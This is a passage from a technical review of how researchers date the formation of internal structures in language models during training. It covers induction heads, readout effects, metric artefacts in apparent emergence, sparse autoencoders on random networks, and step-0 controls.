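The formation dates are rough. The table uses no Pythia checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so Pythia's date is compatible with the window that Olsson and colleagues observed. In a separate check at about 2.1 billion tokens, Pythia's strongest induction head was already well past the threshold. OLMoE's date is that of its first published checkpoint, so its circuit may have formed much earlier. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of architecture, because OLMoE processes about twice as many tokens per step as OLMo, and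 batch and context size affect the formation date.

Overlap can be low because heads joined a circuit or because heads left it. OLMo's circuit began with one head and gained two, so its overlap is a third even though no head dropped out. Pythia and OLMoE did lose strong early heads. The two strongest in OLMoE fell from more than 150 times the baseline attention to three times or less.

Xu removed such heads to check whether they had really left the circuit. When Pythia's circuit had just formed, removing three heads that later lost the induction pattern lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points. By the end of training, these heads had become attention sinks, and removing them made no detectable difference.

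One of OLMoE's early heads had also lost the induction pattern completely, yet removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy on the test by 3 percentage points, from a total of only 4 or 5 per cent. The head had switched to finding earlier occurrences of the current token, which the circuit also uses. It was therefore still part of the circuit, but its role had changed, and someone checking only for the induction pattern would have concluded that it had dropped out. This happened in just one model, and each model is a single training run, so it is unclear how common such changes are.

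Attention sinks behaved differently. Once a head became a sink, it remained one. No sinks formed in the first two layers of any model, which Xu attributes to the architecture. If Xu means that sinks can't form there, the claim is too strong, because Ran-Milo proves that a particular one-layer model must have a sink. Sinks may not have been useful that early in these three models.

### Parts or computation

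If the heads change while the computation stays the same, the learned structure could be either the particular heads or the computation. One reason to choose the heads is that training changes only weights, and researchers act on specific heads when they remove or transplant parts of a model. A timeline should then follow each head separately, and the final circuit has several formation dates. Pythia 1B could copy by about 6 billion tokens, but one of the heads in its final circuit wasn't an induction head at that stage. On this view, part of the final mechanism formed well after the ability did.

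The other way to identify a circuit is by its computation, whichever heads carry it out. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats shared function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. He lists four other ways they can correspond: when they develop, where they are in the model, how they relate to other components, and what geometric form they take. He compared previous-token heads across nine seeds in each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads consistently emerged around step 1,000, but their location varied. In the smallest model, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. He identified the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to predictions.

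Attention heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so which one comes to perform a given computation is largely chance. This is a reason to date when the computation appears, rather than when a particular head starts performing it. Doing so requires retesting every head at every checkpoint, and it gives an early, fairly stable date for copying.

Stability across training runs makes a computation easy to date, but it is also what one would expect if the computation was bound to form. If many runs arrive at the same computation at the same time, the architecture and the general demands of predicting text may explain it as well as any particular training data do.

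The two views also disagree when the part stays the same but its computation changes. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads that turn into function vector heads, which represent the task shown by a set of examples and come to matter most for learning from examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats the two kinds of head as distinct but correlated mechanisms. Someone who follows the head would count an induction head and the function vector head it becomes as one structure, while someone who follows the computation would count two.

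To explain where a behaviour came from, it is better to track the computation than the heads that perform it. If a model learned to copy at 6 billion tokens, it would be odd to withdraw that claim because a different head now does the copying. But the description of the computation has to be specific, because "handles repeated names" would cover both the copying at step 2,000 and the suppression that later corrected it.

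The choice matters most when a timeline continues into post-training. Suppose a base model's tendency to agree with users depends on one head, and after supervised fine-tuning that head does nothing while another does the same job. Someone tracking only the first head could conclude that fine-tuning had built a new mechanism. Heads also replace each other during pretraining, so it is useful to compare how often this happens during fine-tuning with how often it happens over a similar amount of pretraining.

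## How the measurement affects the date and the shape of emergence

Researchers have dated the emergence of induction heads by where the heads attend, of crosscoder features by their decoder norms, and of agreement in Pythia-1B by the model's accuracy. These measurements detect different events, so they can give different dates for the same ability in the same model.

### Decodable, used and expressed

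To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a model needs the information that the subject is plural. This information is *decodable* once a linear probe can tell plural subjects from singular ones using the hidden state, the model's activations at the last token. The model *uses* it once removing or changing it alters the model's later computation. The output *expresses* it once the model scores "are" above "is". Decoder norms mostly show when a feature becomes decodable, since they track how easily a probe can read it, while accuracy shows when the output expresses it.

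Use is harder to date separately from expression, because most tests of use look for a change in the output. For example, the indirect effect that Bayazit and colleagues compute is a change in the log-probabilities of two verbs. It can stay near zero while earlier layers already depend on a feature, if the output can't yet show the difference. Some methods only work once the model expresses the feature. Researchers can't extract a persona vector, a direction for a character trait, from a checkpoint that can't yet write well enough to display the trait.

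Information doesn't necessarily become decodable, then used, then expressed, in that order. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects affected the model's answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layers, a probe read the count easily, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer.

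Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found something similar during training. In each prompt, they paired six names with six tasks, added distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. They also tried to correct wrong answers by steering the model towards the right one. The results for Pythia-1.4B are below. Guessing among the six tasks would give 17 per cent accuracy.

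| Step | Model correct | Probe correct when the model is wrong | Errors corrected by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 23% | 3% |
| 8,000 | 20% | 23% | 80% |
| 143,000 | 32% | 83% | 89% |

By step 8,000, the later layers responded strongly to the right direction when the researchers supplied it, while a random direction corrected only 4 per cent of errors. Yet the probe rarely recovered the right answer from the model's own activations. The model seems to have been able to use this information before its activations reliably contained it. The comparison is rough, because the steering trials were a separate set and the researchers chose the layer separately for each checkpoint. Steering also shows only that the later layers can respond to the direction, not that they normally use it.

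### How the readout affects behavioural dates

The readout, which turns a model's last hidden state $h$ into scores, has one row $w$ for each token. The token's score is $h\cdot w$. Training changes both the hidden state and the readout. If they are $h_1$ and $w_1$ at one checkpoint and $h_2$ and $w_2$ at a later one, the score changes by

$$h_2\cdot w_2 - h_1\cdot w_1 = (h_2-h_1)\cdot w_1 + h_1\cdot(w_2-w_1) + (h_2-h_1)\cdot(w_2-w_1).$$

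The first term on the right-hand side comes from a change in the hidden state alone, the second from a change in the readout alone, and the third from both changing together. Accuracy can't separate them. A model might start to prefer "are" because its hidden state now represents the subject better, or because the readout now responds to information that was already in the hidden state.

*Learning to Read Out* gives an example from Pythia-1B. After "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state at step 1,000 gives "is" the higher score under its own readout but "are" the higher score under the final readout. The hidden state is the same both times, so the whole difference comes from the readout. To see how this can happen, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, 1 for the singular noun nearby and 2 for the plural subject. Suppose also that subtracting the row for "is" from the row for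 "are" gives $(-0.5, 0.2)$ at step 1,000 and $(-0.3, 0.6)$ at the end. The lead of "are" over "is" is then

$$1(-0.5)+2(0.2) = -0.1 \quad\text{and}\quad 1(-0.3)+2(0.6) = 0.9 .$$

Over 320 prompts of this kind, pairing the step-1,000 hidden states with the final readout instead of the early one raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 per cent. But when the researchers rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57 per cent. A rotation preserves the angles between rows, so the gain depends on how the final readout is oriented relative to the early hidden states, not just on how it arranges words. The swap shows that the readout can change the answer, but it is weak evidence that an immature readout was the main obstacle.

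Probes give better evidence of a delay. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe identified the subject's number 93 per cent of the time, while the model's choice of verb was at chance. By step 2,000 both were perfect. The researchers also applied the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints to the step-512 hidden states, and even the best was at chance. So the readout alone can't explain this delay, and the hidden states also had to change before the output could reflect the subject's number.

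Pythia's readout reorganised between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4 to 1.1 per cent of the way through pretraining. Its rows came to reflect word meaning at about the same time. By step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, a probe could detect each of 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows alone. In OLMo 2 7B, the largest change came 1 to 3 per cent of the way through the main pretraining stage, but it didn't stand out clearly from chance.

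To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, the researchers trained three 31-million-parameter models from the same initial weights on the same 10 billion tokens. The models differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was a quarter of normal, normal, or four times normal. At steps 256 and 512, the gap between what a probe could decode and what the output expressed was largest in the slow run and smallest in the fast one. The gap closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast runs and by step 2,048 in the slow run. At step 128, the fast run's loss was 2.08 nats below the slow run's, but by the end of training the three losses were within 0.06 nats of each other.

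An optimiser setting can therefore change the date at which a behaviour appears, even with the same architecture and data. How far this applies to larger models is uncertain. The researchers trained each small model once, and the readout held 42 per cent of its parameters, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. Also, the probe predicted how common the next token was, a much cruder property than grammatical number.

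A date taken from a model's outputs early in training is best treated as the latest date by which the model had learned the information. Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose between steps 64 and 2,000, which includes the whole period when the readout was changing. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score also depends on the readout, though their test of where induction heads attend doesn't. The problem is smaller later in pretraining, because a hidden state usually works best with the readout from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one. Some gaps between probe and output accuracy persist, however. After phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", a probe on Pythia-1B was perfect at step 512, while the model chose the right verb form only 22 per cent of the time at that step and 79 per cent at the end of training.

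Such a gap doesn't prove that the readout has discarded the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample with two possible answers. Answer A always scores 0, while answer B scores −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always chooses A, but B's score reveals which answer is right. A fairer test compares a probe on the hidden state with a probe on the scores. When Ravulapalli and Chadha did this for Pythia-1.4B's errors at the end of training, they found no detectable advantage for the hidden state.

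### One curve, several shapes

The choice of measurement also affects whether emergence looks gradual. Suppose that at step $t$ a model gives the right token a probability of

$$p(t) = \frac{t}{t+3000}.$$

This invented curve has no jumps, and the table scores it in several ways. A choice between two options is right when $p$ exceeds 0.5. A five-token answer is right only if all five tokens are right, and each token is right independently with probability $p$. The last column averages the two-way choice over five items, whose curves use 750, 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 where this one uses 3,000.

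| Step | Probability of the right token | Two-way choice | All five tokens right | Average over five items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.14 | Wrong | 0.00 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | Wrong | 0.00 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | Wrong | 0.01 | 40% |
| 4,000 | 0.57 | Right | 0.06 | 60% |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | Right | 0.20 | 80% |
| 16,000 | 0.84 | Right | 0.42 | 100% |
| 32,000 | 0.91 | Right | 0.64 | 100% |
| 143,000 | 0.98 | Right | 0.90 | 100% |

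The two-way choice flips between steps 2,000 and 4,000, although the probability rises only from 0.40 to 0.57. The average of five such flips climbs steadily. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model improved gradually on every item, when by this score each item changed once.

The time axis affects the curve's apparent shape just as much. The probability rises from 0.1 at step 333 to 0.9 at step 27,000. On a linear axis running to step 143,000, this looks like a steep rise followed by a long plateau, while on a logarithmic axis it looks like a gentle S. A logarithmic axis also makes steady growth look abrupt. If a quantity grows at a constant rate, half of its growth falls in the last doubling of the step count, so it seems to change little for a long time and then shoot up. For this reason, Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based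 Language Models*, looked for abrupt changes on a linear axis. They report one in the words that a model produced while training on Shakespeare, but a single model with 3.6 million parameters is weak evidence about language models in general.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make the curve look abrupt too. With checkpoints only at step 0 and every 40,000 steps, the probability would go from 0 to 0.93 between the first two. Wide spacing can also hide a real event. Pythia-160M goes through an early stage of preferring the wrong name, which is at its worst at step 2,000, so a suite with no checkpoints between steps 0 and 5,000 would probably miss it. With checkpoints every 50 steps, Dahiya and Blondin could place the low point of a separately trained model at step 2,850.

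The spacing between checkpoints can change which internal structure an analysis finds. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) breaks training runs on synthetic sequences down into a few main directions of change. The five leading directions found with checkpoints 200 steps apart had an overlap of 0.85 with those found with checkpoints 100 steps apart, where 1 would be a perfect match. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the overlap fell to 0.53. Pythia's checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, except for the early ones.

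### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the metric?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used the arithmetic behind the five-token column to challenge the popular claim that some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly above a certain size. They argued that if the probability $p$ of getting each token right rises smoothly with size, a score that requires $L$ correct tokens in a row is roughly $p^L$, which stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

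"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92 per cent of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores. GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic became smooth when the score counted wrong tokens instead. Testing on more questions also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was low but above chance. Small tests can easily miss accuracy this low. A model with the 1 per cent accuracy of the five-token answer at step 2,000 would get every question wrong on about 60 per cent of 50-question tests.

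Schaeffer and colleagues' argument concerns model size, but the same arithmetic applies to training time. A sudden rise in accuracy needn't reflect a sudden change in the model, though sudden changes may still happen. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation show jumps even under continuous scores. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for sudden improvement. A set of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below the cut-off, despite an obvious jump.

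*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on training checkpoints, using multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score all began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a similar threshold. This is good evidence that the turning point isn't just a product of all-or-nothing scoring, but the improvement may still be gradual after it begins. Plotting against loss stretches periods when the loss falls quickly and compresses periods when it falls slowly, so a bend that looks sharp on that plot may not look sharp when plotted against training steps.

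Averaging over training runs can also hide a split between them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a small Qwen model, replaced its last attention layer and readout with random weights, and retrained it 80 times. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the runs formed two clusters. One scored near zero because the models hadn't learned to give valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level of guessing. The runs' losses also formed two clusters, so thresholds in the scoring can't explain the split. With 5 per cent exam questions most runs failed, and above 20 per cent they all learned the format.

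Zhao and colleagues conclude that a sudden jump in one series of models can come from a gradual change in the *probability* that a run succeeds. They varied model size and data rather than training time, but the same could be true of checkpoints. A gradual curve averaged over several seeds can also come from an abrupt change in every run, if the changes happen at different steps. In their exam result, much of the split came from the answer format, which shows how easily the ability to express an answer can be mistaken for knowing it.

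The internal change can also be gradual while the behaviour is abrupt. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and only much later, suddenly, succeeds on new ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that the network had been progressing continuously towards the general solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a real internal transition and an artefact of measurement can also occur together, so a sharp rise in a score is not enough to tell them apart.

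Smooth curves are just as ambiguous. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that a model's loss can fall smoothly because it combines many sudden improvements that happen at different times. Their method breaks the loss down by token and by direction of movement in the weights, then groups tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction.

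In a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated some digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. Carries made up only 51 per cent of the best group. When the loss was split by direction, carries made up 97 per cent of one group. In a 40-million-parameter model of English, splitting the loss this way produced groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

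These groups are good evidence that the total loss hides separate skills, but weaker evidence that the model acquires those skills *suddenly*. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a smooth curve has such a point. They report that 36 per cent of the groups in the addition task had a hidden breakthrough, but by their definition this means only that the average breakthrough date came after the total loss had flattened. The method also needs frequent checkpoints, and they applied it only to small models.

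### What to report with a formation date

A report of when a feature formed should state which event the date refers to and the cut-off that defines it. If the date comes from a probe, readers also need the probe's accuracy at step 0. For instance, a probe on Pythia-6.9B with random weights already identified which of two people receives an object with 93 per cent accuracy. For early checkpoints, *Learning to Read Out* recommends reporting the model's own accuracy, a probe's accuracy on the same task and the results of swapping in other readouts. Swapping readouts between a base model and its SFT version could show whether fine-tuning changed a behaviour mainly through the readout.

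The date should be an interval, in tokens as well as steps, from the last checkpoint that fell short of the cut-off to the first that passed it. A change that appears at only one checkpoint is worth checking against the neighbouring ones. For example, Pythia-1B's published readout at step 116,000 is faulty in some way. It gives a loss of 5.55 nats when applied to hidden states from step 47,000, while the readouts before and after it in the comparison give 2.50 and 2.95.

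To call emergence gradual or sudden, researchers need a continuous score, results for separate items and more than one training run, and they need to know the type of axis. Testing a model by comparing only two tokens can also overstate its ability. At the end of training, Pythia-6.9B gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 75 per cent of sentences like the one about the author and the senators, but the right verb was never its most likely next word.

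On 320 subject-verb agreement prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 60 per cent accuracy at step 0 and 93 per cent at step 512, or about 1.1 billion tokens. In the one published run, the model's choice between "is" and "are" was at chance at step 512 and perfect by step 2,000, or about 4.2 billion tokens. Dating when the model began to use the information would require ablations at the same checkpoints.

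## What is already there before training

At step 0, Pythia's weights are random, but its activations already carry information about the text. Each token always gets the same embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the input, and later layers compute from these embeddings. The untrained network therefore represents "keys" differently from "cabinet", although nothing in it relates "keys" to "dogs". An SAE trained on its activations could easily find a feature for "keys". Researchers therefore have to measure whether a feature is absent at step 0, and the measurement is only useful if it can distinguish a random network from a trained one.

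### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Remaining layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original random values | Original random values |
| Fully re-randomised | New random values, scaled like the trained ones | New random values, scaled like the trained ones |
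| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | New random values, scaled like the trained ones |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of web text, with a dictionary 64 times as long as the activation vector and 32 features active per token. For 100 features from each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters read passages that activated the feature and wrote a short explanation of what the feature responds to. In a task called fuzzing, the model then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage fitted the explanation. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

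Features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well, and far better than those from the noise control. In the later layers of the largest model, the trained network's scores declined. Common measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. For two of the models, the researchers tried training the SAEs on ten times more text, and it made little difference.

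Only the noise control scored badly. It uses the trained weights but destroys the link between a token and its embedding, while the random networks are untrained but keep that link. The scores therefore seem to depend mostly on whether tokens have consistent embeddings.

The first version of the paper, from January 2025, suggested that many SAE features reflect the text and the architecture rather than anything the model learned to compute. The final version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026), is more cautious. It limits the similarity between trained and random models to "many settings" and accepts that SAEs may find things in trained models that random ones lack and that the averages don't reveal.

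### Dependence on single tokens

One measure did differ. For each feature, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated the share $p_v$ of its total activation that fell on each token $v$. The entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v,$$

is zero if the feature responds to a single token and about 2.3 if it responds equally to ten.

Entropy rose with depth in trained networks, so features in later layers depended less on particular tokens, but it stayed low in every layer of random networks. For example, a feature in layer 20 of the fully re-randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic explanation described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is wrong but sounds like a learned concept. A feature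 in layer 12 of the step-0 model responded to "trainers" whether the word meant training software or shoes.

High entropy alone doesn't indicate learning, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer. The trained network was distinguished by features that responded to many different tokens and also had explanations that scored well. In random networks, scores tended to fall as entropy rose. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. It can also miss learned features, since a model could learn a low-entropy feature that responds to a single word in only one of its senses.

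*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a measure that depends on computation instead. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs and outputs are SAE features before and after part of the network. In trained networks, the Jacobians were sparse, with most entries close to zero, so each output feature depended on few input features. The Jacobians of re-randomised networks were always substantially less sparse. This suggests that training creates structure that SAEs can help to find, but sparsity is a property of a whole layer and doesn't show when any individual feature emerged.

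### How random layers preserve structure

A toy model from Heap and colleagues shows how a random network can pass on sparse structure that is already in its input. Suppose an input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary $D$, with strengths $z$ that are mostly zero, plus some noise $\varepsilon$. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

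Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the strengths $z$ the same. If one entry of $z$ is non-zero only for "keys", it remains so, and an SAE may be able to recover it. Transformers also add each layer's output to its input, which helps preserve a token's embedding in later layers.

Real layers include non-linear steps, so the researchers also passed artificial data through a small random network that had one. The data combined 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Before the data passed through the network, an SAE could describe them with far fewer active features than it needed for unstructured noise. Afterwards the gap was much smaller, apparently because the network had made the noise sparser. Random layers may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve it, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more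 in Pythia.

Random embeddings can also mislead linear probes. Suppose there are $n$ nouns, each a single token with a random embedding $e_i$ of length $d$. If $n \le d$, these vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so for any labels $y_i$ some vector $w$ satisfies

$$w\cdot e_i = y_i \quad\text{for every } i.$$

Pythia-160M has 768 numbers per embedding, so a probe trained on 300 singular and 300 plural nouns could classify all 600 correctly at step 0. It would have memorised those nouns and should do no better than guessing on others. The exception is rarer nouns whose plural ending the tokeniser splits off, because the probe could detect the shared ending. A step-0 test of a plural feature therefore needs nouns that the probe was not trained on, including irregular ones like "mice".

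### What an interpretability score measures

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. On the trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B models, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first kept its output directions fixed at random values. The second kept its encoder fixed, so random weights determined which text activated each feature. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each output direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

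The soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.5 for guessing, and explained 79 per cent of the variation in activations, compared with 85 per cent. They also matched ordinary SAEs on a test of causal editing, which checks, for instance, whether changing features can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

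Soft-frozen features still have plenty of room to learn, even though they must stay near their random starting directions. A unit vector can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

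The stricter versions give better evidence, but their results are more mixed. With fixed output directions, an SAE explained only 58 per cent of the variation and did worse at editing (about 0.6, compared with 0.73). But its best single feature identified concepts such as sentiment or programming language as well as an ordinary SAE's did. With a fixed encoder, about 30 per cent of features still had interpretability scores above 0.7. A large random dictionary evidently contains many directions that happen to fit a readable description.

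Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them much rarer than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features while explaining 71 per cent of the variation. The fourth, the type that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43 per cent. All four mostly found the most common features. An SAE could therefore miss a rare feature that the network has at step 0, so a feature's absence from the step-0 dictionary is also weak evidence.

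The scoring task also has weaknesses. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAE features. In 91 per cent of the passages that activated a feature, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the centre. A rule that gave the answer "yes" whenever the centre token was marked, without using the explanation, scored 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations scored 0.838. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule's score would fall to 0.880, which is no longer clearly better than the language models' score.

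Only a few test items could reveal whether the language models relied on this shortcut, and those items showed no sign that they did. The shortcut probably doesn't explain Heap and colleagues' result either, because a judge that relied on the marks should have given the noise control high scores too. Still, a high fuzzing score doesn't by itself show that an explanation is right. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without using the explanation.

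Even a perfect score would only show that a description predicts when a feature is active, and a description such as "responds to the word *papers*" can do that for a feature in a random network.

### Features that exist from the start

Crosscoders also find features at step 0. These "initialisation features" dip near step 128 and recover before slowly fading. Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to all twelve layers of Pythia-160M and plotted 50 random features from each. Most features in the first two layers existed from initialisation, which they link to earlier findings that early layers mainly represent single tokens.

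The dip is hard to interpret because the crosscoder's rescaling can lower a feature's norm when something else in the activations grows. Decoder norms alone also can't show whether the original feature survived and recovered or training produced a new one for the same tokens.

Stecher and colleagues found that some long-lasting features in Pythia were already weakly active at step 0, meaning active on between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the sampled tokens. They report that this was true of 31 per cent of the long-lasting features in Pythia-410M. For Pythia-160M, they give 35 per cent in the main text, roughly 40 in a figure caption and 39 in an appendix table, which is 18 to 20 of that model's 51 long-lasting features.

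The table also shows the share rising to 47 and then 54 per cent under stricter definitions of "long-lasting", but this is because the stricter definitions removed only features that had no precursor. All three percentages work out at 20 features, while the total falls to 43 and then 37. The rise is therefore not further evidence that lasting features come from the random weights.

Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training partly amplifies structure from the random weights. One would also expect these precursors if a random network and a trained one both distinguish the same tokens. Many of the long-lasting features respond to stray bytes or particular word endings, which the input already separates. Comparing models trained from different seeds could help decide between these explanations. If features for the same tokens become long-lasting whatever the random weights, the text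 explains them better than structure that happened to be in the initial weights.

The number of active features does not show whether a network has learned anything. Across four layers of Pythia-160M, the SAEs had 3,327 active features at step 0, 3,198 at step 1,000 and 2,408 at the end of training. The number of broad features, whose tokens include the tokens of at least ten other features, rose from 190 at step 0 to 751 at step 1,000, then fell to 254 by the end.

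### What a random transformer can be made to do

A random network might also contain useful computations that its random embeddings fail to trigger. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) tested this by freezing the middle layers at their random values and training only the input embeddings and the readout. If such a model learns a task, its random layers must already be able to perform it when the input is suitably encoded.

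The models had two layers and represented each token with 1,024 numbers. The tasks were addition modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives median accuracy on new examples over ten runs.

| Task | Only the readout trained | Embeddings and readout trained | Everything trained |
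|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a marked value | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

On the marked-value task, the random, untrained layers even showed the attention pattern of an induction circuit. One head attended from each value to the marker before it, and a head in the next layer attended from the final marker to the correct value.

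The induction circuit wasn't simply present at step 0, though. Training only the readout, which amounts to fitting a linear probe to the untrained network's final activations, mostly failed. Training had to adjust the embeddings so that the activations fell in a small subspace where the random layers happened to compute the right thing. The network also had to be wide. With 16 numbers per token instead of 1,024, accuracy on the marked-value task fell to 7.5 per cent.

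Frozen layers were much less useful for tasks that require storing a lot of information. On a test of memorising arbitrary pairings, a random transformer learned 4.5 per cent of them and a fully trained one learned 80.5 per cent. On simple children's stories, a random transformer reached a prediction loss of 2.64 nats, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained one. The random transformer's sentences were largely grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense.

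Zhong and Andreas don't know whether ordinary training develops these latent computations or builds different ones. Their results therefore fit the view that the architecture makes some algorithms easy to learn, but they don't show that Pythia's induction heads were there before training. Even if a test at step 0 finds no induction, the random layers might still be able to support it.

### What a step-0 control can decide

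A step-0 control applies the same measurement to the untrained network, using the same text and cut-off. If a feature responds to "papers" in both the trained and untrained networks, its presence after training is not evidence of learning. This is the case for most single-token features, many word fragments, and any category that a probe has memorised as a list of words. Training may still have changed such a feature's direction or led later layers to use it, but those claims need separate evidence.

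Many features are only partly a product of training. The feature for "firm" that Xu and colleagues followed responded to the word in every sense at first and mainly to companies by the end. A random network can respond to the token, but training added the preference for one sense. A useful control would therefore compare the feature's responses to "the US firm" and "a firm mattress" at both checkpoints, instead of testing whether it is active on "firm".

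The control does not rule out features that group unrelated tokens by meaning and also work on words not used to fit the SAE or probe. One example would be a feature for plural subjects that covers "mice" as well as "keys". Another would be a feature that marks a claim as the user's own, whether it follows "I'm sure" or "everyone knows", which is closer to what sycophancy would require. For these features, growth from near zero is good evidence that training built the structure, but it isn't evidence that particular training data were necessary, because an attention sink is also absent at step 0 and forms on almost any text.

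Heap and colleagues found that networks re-randomised to match the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained network more closely than the step-0 network did. A difference from step 0 can therefore partly reflect the size of the weights, which researchers can check for by repeating the test on a re-randomised copy. The copy's embeddings also need to be random, because a feature that survives in a copy with trained embeddings may have been learned in them, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it was there before training.

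## How to show that emergence depends on the data

A feature's growth from near zero doesn't show whether the training text mattered. To find out, researchers have to compare cases that differ. There are four main ways to do this, listed here roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Method | What varies | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with data content | How often the text mentions different things | Structure forms where the relevant text is common |
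| Other seeds and data orders | Initial weights and batches | The result isn't an accident of one run |
| Attribution to examples | The estimated effect of each training example | Some text contributes more than the rest |
| Retraining on altered text | The text itself | Changing the text changes the structure |

### Counting facts in the training text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how models recall facts, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each of 25 kinds of fact, they looked for a linear map from the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") to the hidden state that produces the object ("trumpet"). They scored each map by how often they could use it to edit the subject's activation and make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar".

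OLMo's training batches are public, so researchers could count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight checkpoints. The counts correlated with the scores at 0.82. In the 7-billion-parameter model, kinds of fact whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average nearly always scored above 0.9, both at 41 billion training tokens and at 2 trillion. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this took about 4,000 occurrences.

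A fixed developmental schedule would not produce this pattern, since the time of emergence depends on what the model has processed. But common facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons. A country's largest city differs from a star's constellation in more than how often people write about it, and Merullo and colleagues did not vary that frequency to test its effect.

### Ten seeds, one corpus

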